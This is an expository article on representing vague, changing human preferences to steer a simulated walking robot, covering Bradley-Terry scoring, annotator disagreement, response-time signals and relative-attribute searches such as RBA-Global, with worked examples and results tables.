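# Representing vague and changing human preferences to steer an agent's behaviour

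## Vague and changing preferences, and the parts of a system that acts on them

Preference-based control is a branch of machine learning in which an agent's goals come from people's judgements of behaviour instead of a formula that an engineer writes in advance. It exists because people are much better at judging behaviour than defining it, and because their preferences change. For example, a user watching a simulated two-legged robot walk might want it to move "more like a person", and later want it to move more slowly as well. The user doesn't give a formula for either request, the second request comes after the engineers have finished training the robot, and another user might ask for something else.

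The walker and the program that controls it are together called the agent. At each moment the agent is in some state (the positions and velocities of its body parts) and takes an action (a torque at each joint). Its policy is the rule by which it chooses the next action. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of its states, with or without the actions, and a clip is a short trajectory shown to a person. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward. An offline dataset is a fixed collection of recorded trajectories from which an agent learns without acting. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) made such a dataset of a similar walker for *AlignDiff*, a system for customising robot behaviour. They trained 32 policies with randomly chosen target speeds and heights, and recorded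 3.2 million time steps of the resulting behaviour.

### What makes a preference abstract

A preference is abstract when the person recognises the wanted behaviour on sight but cannot write it as a formula. The usual illustration is Humanoid, a simulated human body that serves researchers as a shared test. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, one version of it, the reward at each step is roughly

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\|a\|^2 - \text{contact penalty}$$

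The 5 points are for staying upright, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, and $a$ is the list of 17 joint torques. Every term is sensible, but none concerns looking like a person, and the default weights even allow some very strange running. Each torque lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the largest possible torque penalty is about 0.27 points, which an extra 0.22 metres per second offsets. Ignoring the contact penalty, an agent that flails every joint at full force therefore gets more reward if the flailing makes it slightly faster.

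Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) write in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* that in another version of the benchmark, whose reward also combines speed and control force, the agent learns to run at the specified speed, but unnaturally. They attribute the difficulty to tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state.

Later experiments measured the gap between how much reward an agent earns and how natural its movement looks. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two humanoid agents that earned similar rewards on most tasks. One had learned from reward alone, while the other had first learned to track motion-capture recordings of people. Forty-six students watched pairs of clips about ten seconds long. They judged the agent trained on motion capture more natural in 96% of responses and the two equally natural in the other 4%. On a staircase,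 the reward-only agent earned the higher reward by rolling up the stairs. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with 50 evaluators. On tasks defined by a reward, the evaluators judged the agent with the higher reward more natural in 4% of cases, and an agent that had human motion data to imitate more natural in 83%.

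Since both winners had recordings of people to copy, these results show that the rewards did not fully determine the gait, though a more detailed reward might. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) approximates a natural gait with many hand-written terms from biomechanics, including terms for foot contact, arm swing and angular momentum. How abstract a preference is therefore depends partly on who holds it, because a specialist can partly express it in formulas and the user in front of the screen cannot. On a real robot, the gait also has practical effects. According to *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026), an unnatural mechanical gait can intimidate people, make annoying noise and wear out the feet.

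Users can usually say something about what they want, though. Guan and colleagues give the example of a household humanoid robot whose owners want it to walk more softly and take smaller steps while people are sleeping. The owners can say in which direction the robot's gait should change, even though they cannot define the gait they want.

### Three kinds of change, and noise

Dong and colleagues call the other half of the problem mutability, by which they mean that preferences vary among individuals and change over time. Variation with context should be treated separately because it calls for a different remedy.

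People's preferences differ even for household tasks. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) reports interviews with five people about older adults' preferences for a household robot, covering 74 to 85 tasks each. Agreement between pairs of interviewees averaged 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, but agreement this low suggests that a single default behaviour may not suit everyone.

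One person's wishes also vary with the situation, though it is less clear whether the underlying preference does. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a robot arm that may pass freely over a stove when it is cold but should keep away when it is hot. On the paper's account, the person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, and the heat changes how much the distance to the stove matters. Similarly, the walker's user may always have disliked noise, which only becomes a problem when somebody is asleep. A system that learns this can store one preference with the time of day as an input, instead of treating each evening as a change of mind and having to relearn it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no static preference model can capture such situational variation.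 That seems right for a model that ignores the situation, but too strong for one that takes the relevant context as an input.

A preference has shifted over time if it differs even when the context is the same. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review the evidence for several causes. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and social approval, and older adults to emotionally meaningful relationships. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, as when a user picks a gait without quite knowing why. A population's preferences can also drift without any individual changing, as younger generations replace older ones. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personalisation under changing preferences, draws on what economists call projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely our future tastes will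 resemble our present ones. A user who chooses a walking style "for good" is therefore probably overestimating how long it will suit them.

Noise is variation in answers when the underlying preference stays the same. Showing the same person the same pair of clips again, under the same conditions, helps distinguish noise from other causes of variation. If the person's answers change at random, the variation is noise. If two users each repeat their own answer but disagree with each other, they want different things. If one user's answers change between noon and midnight and change back the next day, the cause is context. If they are steady within each week but different by the summer, the preference has probably shifted.

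*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic inconsistency in two collections of human ratings. Between random answers and settled preferences, it identifies a large class of answers that people construct on the spot from whatever is salient. Such answers carry some information, but they may not hold in a new setting. Repeating questions to check consistency also fails to reveal when annotators interpret them differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be perfectly consistent while they answer different questions. "Humanness" has the same problem. Dong and colleagues told their annotators to judge similarity to human movement, but also to mark down falling, shaking and unstable standing, so a high score may partly mean that the robot stayed on its feet.

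More data averages out random noise but does not remove real disagreement between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 result about fitting a single score to the pooled answers of people who want different things. Even with unlimited data, the score converges to a Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win comparisons and ignores how much each person cares. Nine users who mildly prefer a brisk walker will therefore outvote one who is frightened by it.

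### The preference profile and the senses of "zero-shot"

A preference profile is a set of numbers that specifies what the user wants from the agent. It may contain target strengths for named qualities, weights on several objectives, or a user vector. A user vector is a short list of numbers, inferred from one person's comparisons, that represents how that person differs from others. Zero-shot switching is changing a trained agent's behaviour by giving it a new profile, with no further training. For example, when night falls, the user can change one number in the profile to make the trained walker slow down.

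Some systems that accept such numbers must retrain the agent when the user's preferences change. In Guan and colleagues' method, the user asks for more or less of some quality, the system adjusts the reward function, and the agent updates its policy to match. This repeats for around ten rounds of feedback. Dong and colleagues object that constant retraining gives users a poor experience, and they designed AlignDiff to avoid it. They grant that simpler methods can also switch behaviours without retraining, such as conditional behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to imitate recorded actions given a description of the wanted behaviour. But they argue that such methods are not expressive enough to capture diverse preferences.

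Researchers use "zero-shot" to describe handling a new profile, a new user or a new task, and success with one implies little about the others. AlignDiff's main claim is about new profiles, where the user supplies the numbers and the agent follows them.

A system starts with no numbers to represent a new user's preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers them from a small set of the user's comparisons in one pass through a network. This requires no retraining, but it is usually called few-shot because the user must supply some answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) doesn't need those answers, and ranks candidate texts using only a profile of the user's content. It is zero-shot in the sense that it uses no preference labels, not that it needs no training.

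The strictest use of "zero-shot" concerns new tasks. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, require an agent to behave optimally for reward functions unknown during training, without fine-tuning, explicit planning or substantial computation once the reward is given. AlignDiff doesn't meet that definition because it plans as it acts and accepts only profiles over a fixed list of qualities. Dong and colleagues report that their walker crossed gaps and avoided obstacles after training on plain locomotion, but a human instructor adjusted its speed, torso height and stride along the way, so the instructor did a good part of the problem-solving.

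### The formal problem

Dong and colleagues define the task without a reward. They fix a set of $k$ attributes, $\alpha = \{\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k\}$, which for their walker are speed, torso height, stride length, left-right leg preference and humanness. They assume a function $\zeta$ that maps a trajectory $\tau$ to $k$ attribute strengths, each between 0 (weakest) and 1 (strongest). These strengths are relative, not physical units, so a speed of 0.2 means "near the slow end".

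The user's preference is then a pair. The target vector $v_{\text{targ}}$ gives the wanted strength of each attribute, and the mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the attributes the user cares about. The agent needs a policy $\pi(s \mid v_{\text{targ}}, m)$, one that takes the preference as an input alongside the state $s$, and that minimises

$$\big\| \left(v_{\text{targ}} - \zeta(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau])\right) \circ m \big\|_1$$

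The formula subtracts the strengths that the agent shows from the strengths that the user wants, multiplies each difference by its entry in the mask, and adds up the absolute values. Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau]$ is the average trajectory under the policy. This is an idealisation, since the average of two walks that are out of step need not be a walk. In practice one scores actual trajectories.

Take three attributes and suppose that the walker can produce two gaits:

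| | Speed | Stride length | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Gait B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

By day the user asks only for a human-like walk, so the humanness target is 0.9 and the mask is (0, 0, 1). Gait A misses the target by 0.05 and gait B by 0.20, so the agent should choose A. At night the user adds a speed target of 0.2, and the mask becomes (1, 0, 1). Gait A now misses the two targets by a total of 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, and gait B by 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The change in profile alone should make the agent switch to B.

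The mask is necessary because without it the system would treat a target of 0 as a request for the value 0. Suppose the system had no mask and filled the daytime targets for speed and stride with zeros to leave them blank. Gait A would then miss by 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.40 and gait B by 0.75, so a user who never mentioned speed would get the slow walk at noon. However, the mask can only switch an attribute on or off, so a user who cares about both speed and humanness, but twice as much about humanness, cannot use it to express that difference.

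A complete system is a chain of five parts. First, people compare clips. Second, a statistical model turns the comparisons into scores. This is typically the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the odds of choosing one clip over another to the difference between their scores. Third, a profile records the user's wishes as numbers, which get their meaning from the scores. Fourth, the agent produces behaviour to fit the profile, which AlignDiff does by generating candidate trajectories and picking the closest match. Fifth, something has to update the profile when the user's wishes change. In AlignDiff, the user does this.

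## Turning pairwise comparisons into scores

A pairwise comparison yields only a winner, but an agent needs numerical scores. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to build a scale from judgements about which of two things has more of some quality. Most preference learning now uses the version that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s.

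In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier in some domains. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

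### The model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every clip a score $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. Suppose people choose clip A over clip B 75% of the time, and B over clip C 90% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, with natural logarithms of 1.10 and 2.20. A's score is therefore 3.30 higher than C's, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1. The model predicts that people will choose A over C about 96% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

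With thousands of clips, engineers don't work out each score by hand. They train a reward model, a learned function that gives behaviour a score meant to reflect what a person prefers. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a neural network gives a reward to each step of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person actually gave:

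$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, y_A \log P(A \text{ beats } B) + y_B \log P(B \text{ beats } A) \,\big]$$

The label $(y_A, y_B)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose A, (0, 1) if they chose B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the network scores A one point above B, it gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chose A, 1.31 if they chose B, and 0.81 for a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so ties pull scores together. Two ties have the same effect as one vote each way, so the model cannot distinguish people who find two gaits equally good from people who disagree about them. Christiano and colleagues also let contractors answer that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out.

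If everyone chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. Engineers have to keep the scores from growing without limit. Guan and colleagues limited each clip's total to between −20 and 20, while Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in the network.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious. One slip on a pair ten points apart gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under theirs. With the 10% assumption, the same 75% and 90% answers correspond to gaps of 1.25 and 2.83, and the prediction for A over C drops from 96% to 94%. The scores therefore depend on what kind of mistakes we assume people make, as well as on their answers.

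### What the scores mean

Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 100 to every clip's score changes no prediction, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. When the score is a sum over steps, adding a constant to every step is harmless only if the two clips are equally long, because a positive constant raises the longer clip's score more. The size of a point is also partly a convention. Elo ratings in chess use the same model with a different unit, in which a gap of 1.10 would be 191 Elo points.

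The gaps also depend on how noisy the annotators are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the score difference by a number $\theta$ that reflects how committed the annotator is to the task. At $\theta = 1$ the ordinary model holds, and at $\theta = 0$ the annotator answers at random. Take a second group of annotators who like exactly the same clips as the first, but whose $\theta$ is 0.5:

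| | Careful annotators ($\theta = 1$) | Noisier annotators ($\theta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75%, gap 1.10 | 63%, gap 0.55 |
| B over C | 90%, gap 2.20 | 75%, gap 1.10 |
| A over C | 96%, gap 3.30 | 84%, gap 1.65 |

The order is the same but every gap is half as big. An engineer who fitted the ordinary model to the second group would conclude that they care half as much. Collecting more choices would not correct the mistake, because mild preferences with careful answers produce the same percentages as strong preferences with careless ones. Scores from two groups of annotators are therefore not on the same scale unless something else links the two sets. The same is true of scores on two separate attributes, such as speed and humanness.

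Ordinal information gives the order of the options, and cardinal information also gives how much better one is than another. Bradley-Terry scores look cardinal, but the model derives the size of each gap from how often one option is chosen over the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. If 95% of people prefer a walker without a faint squeak, and 95% prefer a walker that doesn't fall down the stairs, both gaps come out at 2.94 because people notice the two improvements equally reliably, although the owner presumably cares far more about the stairs. The paper also reports that the model did poorly at predicting the strengths of preference that annotators stated directly. Real datasets usually contain each pair only once, it adds, so the network has to estimate the choice frequency from answers about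 other pairs.

If the agent only has to pick the better of two gaits, knowing their order is enough. When outcomes are uncertain, it also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Similarly, whether a brisk gait that ends in a fall once in a thousand walks is better than a dull one that never does depends on how much worse a fall is than a dull walk.

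### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose half of the users choose a fast gait over a slow one 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The gap between the two gaits' scores is 2.20 points in each half, but in opposite directions. Together, the users choose the fast gait 50% of the time, so the pooled gap is zero. A population in which nobody cared about speed would produce the same result.

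If each person answers once and anonymously, the data can't distinguish these two populations. Asking each person twice would distinguish them, because the two answers would match 82% of the time in the divided population and only 50% of the time in the indifferent one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that no method can learn users' average reward from anonymous choices. It also shows that knowing which pairs of answers came from the same user is enough for a partial correction, and models that separate users build on this kind of information.

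In the example with two gaits, pooling at least gets the average right, since the average of 2.20 and −2.20 is zero. With more options it can also get the order wrong. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers who score summaries by length:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
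| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The medium summary is the worst on average, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so the pooled model ranks it first. This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the difference in scores grows. A difference of 1 point moves the probability from 50% to 73%, and a difference of 4 points moves it to 98%, so a preference four times as strong has only about twice the effect.

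For one person, or for people who agree, noise shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order. When people disagree, pooling their answers also means that noise can change the order. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups disagree about three options, and making everyone noisier by halving $\theta$ swaps the top two. Oddly, the noisier annotators produce the order that matches the average scores. More noise makes the relevant part of the curve straighter, so strong preferences keep more of their weight.

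The choice of clips to show people can also change the order. In the same example, raising the third option's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited answers. An engineer who adds extra clips of a shuffling gait could therefore change whether the fast or the slow gait ranks first. Shirali and colleagues applied the same analysis to real data from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. Pooling put first an answer that every political group ranked only second or third, and a moderate change in the mix of alternatives removed it from first place.

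### Choices that no score can fit

The model assumes that a clip has the same score in every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives a test from this assumption: the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, as before, but choose A over C only 80% of the time. The log-odds around the loop sum to 1.10 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 1.91, so no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. The choices still support the order A, B, C, but the gaps between the scores are unreliable.

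Intransitive choices, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are worse because they destroy the order too. They can arise even if every individual is consistent. If one user ranks the clips A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three clips the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although each pair had a clear majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that no reward model of any form can represent a cycle.

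That paper's assumption that a single person never has cyclic preferences seems too strong. Somebody might compare A with B mainly on speed, B with C on noise, and C with A on posture. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that this uneven attention generally makes the comparisons fail the loop test, and that the fitted scores can then reverse the order the person would give after careful thought. Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores are right, either. A habitual bias towards familiar or concise answers is consistent around every loop, so the model fits it exactly, even when it outweighs what the person would prefer on reflection.

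Some newer models represent cycles explicitly by working with pairs of items instead of giving each item one score. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), early versions needed a lot of computation because the number of pairs to evaluate grows with the square of the number of candidates. These models also don't settle what an agent should aim for, since a population with a true cycle has no favourite gait.

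The last assumption is that people contradict themselves at random, and more often when two clips are close in score. The link with closeness has some support. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgements of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with less consistency when they had first called one answer only slightly better. The assumption of randomness looks weaker. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in human ratings leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Bradley-Terry has no term for mistakes that lean one way, so it treats them as preferences.

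### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and software can easily record how long they take. Most work on response times uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves randomly, but drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in value between the two options. The person chooses one option if the total reaches $+b$ first and the other if it reaches $-b$ first. A cautious person has a large $b$, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes.

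If one ignores the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with log-odds of $2bv$. That is the problem of the noisy annotators in another form, because choices reveal only the product of caution and preference. The times supply the missing piece. Write $z = +1$ when the person chooses the first option and $z = -1$ otherwise, and let $t$ be the response time. Then

$$\frac{\text{average } z}{\text{average } t} = \frac{v}{b}$$

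The choices give $b \times v$ and this ratio gives $v / b$, so together they determine both $b$ and $v$. Decision times are especially useful when choices are nearly unanimous. Distinguishing a clip that wins 99% of the time from one that wins 99.9% takes thousands of answers using choices alone, but the model predicts that, with the same boundary, decisions take about a third less time for the second clip.

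In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use the ratio to adapt to new people. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a few of a person's comparisons and predict that person's next choice without retraining. They prove that a simplified, single-layer version given only choices can stay wrong about some people no matter how many comparisons it reads. When it is also given response times, its error shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

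The proof makes strong assumptions: the reward is a weighted sum of known features, decisions follow the drift-diffusion model with a common boundary, and many annotators with the same reward answer the same questions, so that their choices and times can be averaged. The method therefore identifies the reward of a type of person, and an individual's reward only insofar as the individual belongs to such a group. Sun and colleagues also describe adaptation from choices alone as impossible even for expressive networks, but their theorem covers only networks that decode the answers with a fixed linear rule. Under the same assumptions about the reward, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices from one person would recover that person's weights, up to the usual uncertainty about scale.

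Their experiments measured how often the prediction was correct. One set used simulated people, and the other used recorded choices by 42 participants between pairs of foods, where the participant received one item of the chosen pair at random. These are the results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 16 example choices per person in the food test:

| | Choices only | Choices and times |
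|---|---|---|
| Simulated people like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar participants | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new participants | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The improvement for new people is large in simulation, where the times are generated from the assumed model, but smaller with real data. With four example choices, the gain for new participants was about two points.

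*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead estimates the average preference of a population in which each anonymous person answers once. Choices alone cannot identify this average, as the pooling examples showed. The paper proves that choices and response times together can, even when the boundary is not known in advance, provided that everyone shares the same one. The method recovers only the average, not each person's preference. On 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and ten dollars later, its estimate was about 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for Bradley-Terry. Both are close, and the target was itself an average of Bradley-Terry fits to each participant.

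The weakest assumption is that all annotators share the same boundary. If they differ in caution, the boundary estimate converges to that of the least cautious person, although grouping annotators by task or interface can help. Reading time is another difficulty, which the paper corrects for only when it is the same for everyone, leaving varying reading times as an open problem. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers partial protection with a training loss designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

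ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes a weaker assumption, that faster answers indicate stronger preferences only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. In simulations it matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83% of the data. But on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the recorded times included filling in ratings and justifications. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better, raising the score on a separate test of reward models by 3 points. But agreement is a risky substitute, because a pair that sharply divides people looks the same as one that nobody feels strongly about.

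For a walking robot, the time spent watching may be the biggest obstacle to using response times. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to view two clips and answer, so viewing alone could have taken up much of that time. Clips of a fixed length would make viewing time nearly constant, which the correction for reading time can handle. But viewers can also decide halfway through a clip or replay it, and the experiments with food, money and chatbot answers don't show how well response times would work then.

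## Describing a vague preference by the strength of named attributes

Annotators can compare two clips on a single attribute, such as how fast the walker moves or how much it looks like a person, instead of saying which clip is better. People with opposite tastes often agree on these comparisons. In the earlier example, half of the users preferred a fast gait and half a slow one, so their pooled answers came to 50% and looked like indifference. Nearly all of them would have agreed on which gait was faster. The preference profile can then record each user's taste as the speed that user wants.

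Guan and colleagues use the term relative behavioural attribute (RBA) for a quality by which people can rank clips. They took the idea from computer vision, where researchers had ranked still images the same way. Movement is harder to rank because some qualities, such as softness, appear only over several moments, though a single moment can show the size of a step.

A vague preference becomes usable once it can be placed on a scale for a named attribute. Owners who want a quieter robot at night, for example, can ask for softer movement. Choosing the better of two clips gives at most one bit of information and doesn't show which of the many differences between them mattered. Asking for softer movement identifies the attribute to change and rules out part of its scale. If people can distinguish eight levels of softness and each answer halves the range, three answers are enough to find the right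 level. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) similarly describes relative feedback, such as "more to the left", as a good balance between ease of use and information.

Training on separate attributes doesn't necessarily make the output much better. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) trained an image generator on separate attributes instead of a single better-or-worse label. The generator's score on ImageReward, a learned measure of how much people like an image, rose only from 0.9296 to 0.9312. For a walking robot, the main attraction of separate attributes is that different users can ask for different behaviour.

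In Guan and colleagues' scheme, the engineers who build the agent first create a scale for each attribute by ordering clips. Users later say only whether they want "more" or "less" of an attribute. Guan and colleagues offer two ways of doing this, RBA-Global and RBA-Local.

### RBA-Global

RBA-Global starts with a network $f$ that takes a state $s$ and a code $e_\alpha$ for the attribute, and returns a number. The strength of attribute $\alpha$ in a clip $\tau$ is the sum over the clip's states:

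$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, e_\alpha)$$

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the winner of a comparison is the clip that shows more of the attribute, regardless of which clip people prefer. The code that identifies the attribute can be its position in a list or a language model's numerical encoding of its description. A clip's strengths on all $k$ attributes form a vector $v(\tau)$.

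These strengths grade a finished clip, while an agent in training needs a reward at every step. Guan and colleagues considered giving one reward at the end, based on the distance between the clip's strengths and the target, but such rewards are usually hard to optimise. They instead train a second network, $r(s \mid v_{\text{targ}})$, to give a higher total reward to clips whose strengths are closer to the target. Nobody has to label anything at this stage. The program draws three clips from the dataset, uses the strengths of one as the target, and compares the other two, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$:

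$$\tau_i \text{ wins if } \|v(\tau_i) - v_{\text{targ}}\|_2 < \|v(\tau_j) - v_{\text{targ}}\|_2 - \xi$$

The small margin $\xi$ leaves near-ties unlabelled. Suppose the target is −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. A clip with strengths (−1.0, 2.5) is 0.71 from the target and a clip with strengths (0.5, 2.0) is 2.0 from it, so the first clip is preferred even though it is slightly off on both attributes.

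The system can work out these numbers from the user's feedback. For each attribute, it keeps a lower and an upper bound, which start at the weakest and strongest scores in the dataset, and shows behaviour aimed at the midpoint. If softness runs from −8 to 8, the system first aims at 0. When the user asks for softer movement, it raises the lower bound to 0 and aims at 4. If that is too soft, it lowers the upper bound to 4 and aims at 2. The user can comment on several attributes in the same round.

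This is a binary search, so it is fast. But a user who says "softer" by mistake in the first round rules out half of the scale, and the basic procedure cannot restore it.

### RBA-Local

In RBA-Global, the target vector needs an entry for every attribute, so adding new attributes is awkward. RBA-Local does not use scales. Its reward, $r(s \mid \alpha, h, \tau_c)$, depends on the clip $\tau_c$ the user has just watched, the attribute $\alpha$ the user mentioned, and the direction $h$, which is either more or less. The reward should favour the smallest noticeable change in that attribute while keeping everything else the same.

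To teach it this, the engineers pair each shown clip $\tau_c$ with a clip $\tau_t$ that differs from it by such a change. Training makes $\tau_t$ beat other clips $\tau_n$, drawn at random from the dataset:

$$P(\tau_t \text{ beats } \tau_n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_t) - R(\tau_n))}}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} r(s \mid \alpha, h, \tau_c)$$

Most random clips change the attribute too much, hardly change it, or change something else as well, so the network learns to score all of these lower.

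In principle, one such network could handle any number of attributes. But the engineers have to find pairs of clips that differ in one respect by the right amount, and people can reasonably disagree about which differences are noticeable. The search is also slower, because the user can move only one small step at a time. Going from the lowest of eight levels to the highest takes seven requests.

### How many answers the search needed

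Guan and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total:

- a walker, with step size and softness
- an arm lifting objects, with speed and instability
- a car changing lanes, with sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind
- a snake, with width of its bends, compression and speed

Each task had 20 target behaviours that were not in the dataset. A trial succeeded if the agent came close enough to the target within 500 answers, with a tolerance that divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels. The baseline was ordinary preference learning, in which the user only says which of two clips is better. The table gives the success rate and the average number of answers in successful trials. The same figures appear in *RBAs*, a 2023 workshop version of the paper. In the rows marked L, attributes are identified by their description in words.

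| | Lane change | Arm | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 95%, 3.95 | 100%, 2.80 | 85%, 4.17 | 100%, 3.75 |
| RBA-Global-L | 100%, 3.05 | 100%, 2.50 | 80%, 6.38 | 95%, 3.78 |
| RBA-Local | 70%, 7.07 | 70%, 12.23 | 55%, 6.45 | 95%, 5.47 |
| RBA-Local-L | 90%, 5.78 | 80%, 10.75 | 60%, 4.17 | 90%, 5.16 |
| Ordinary preference learning | 100%, 162.3 | 60%, 159.5 | 5%, none given | 100%, 84.6 |

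RBA-Global reached 76 of the 80 targets, usually with three or four answers. Ordinary preference learning reached 53, and needed between 85 and 162 answers on average in the three tasks where it regularly succeeded. These averages leave out failures, so they make methods that fail on hard targets look better than they are. On the snake, for example, RBA-Local-L needed the same number of answers on average as RBA-Global, but reached 12 targets rather than 17.

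RBA-Global is about as fast as a binary search should be, since finding one level out of five to ten takes two or three halvings. When Guan and colleagues demanded five to ten times finer precision, the average number of answers it needed rose to about seven or eight, close to what the extra halvings would add. However, its success rate fell to between 55% and 80%, so scales and rewards that were good enough for coarse requests were often inadequate for fine ones.

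Programs gave all the answers in place of people. For softness, the program used the walker's speed and how fast its feet landed. The test therefore shows that the search works for a user who never makes mistakes and who means the same thing by "soft" as the engineers do. The agent also didn't learn a new policy in each round. According to the code's documentation, which Dong and colleagues quote, the system sampled many runs from the scripts or policies that had produced the dataset and picked the one with the highest reward. Retraining a real agent after each answer would be much slower.

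The count also excludes the engineers' work. Guan and colleagues report that RBA-Global needed about 200 labelled clips, and their orderings, to learn two attributes. The orderings took no human effort in simulation because the program could measure every clip. If people had to sort all 200 clips by pairwise comparison, they would need at least about 1,250 comparisons per attribute, or 2,500 for two. If each user then had to give 80 to 160 fewer answers, the answers saved would equal those comparisons after roughly 15 to 30 users. A complete ordering is probably unnecessary, but the advantage still depends on many people using the same scales.

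Both methods failed more often near the ends of the scales, such as when the target was a very soft or very reckless walk. In one RBA-Global trial, the system raised the step-size target from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps didn't get longer and the search got stuck. To find the cause, Guan and colleagues plotted the learned strengths against the program's measurements. The two rose together even at the extremes, so the researchers attributed the failures to the reward network. Its task is harder because it needs a different ordering of clips for every target, while the strength network learns a single ordering for each attribute.

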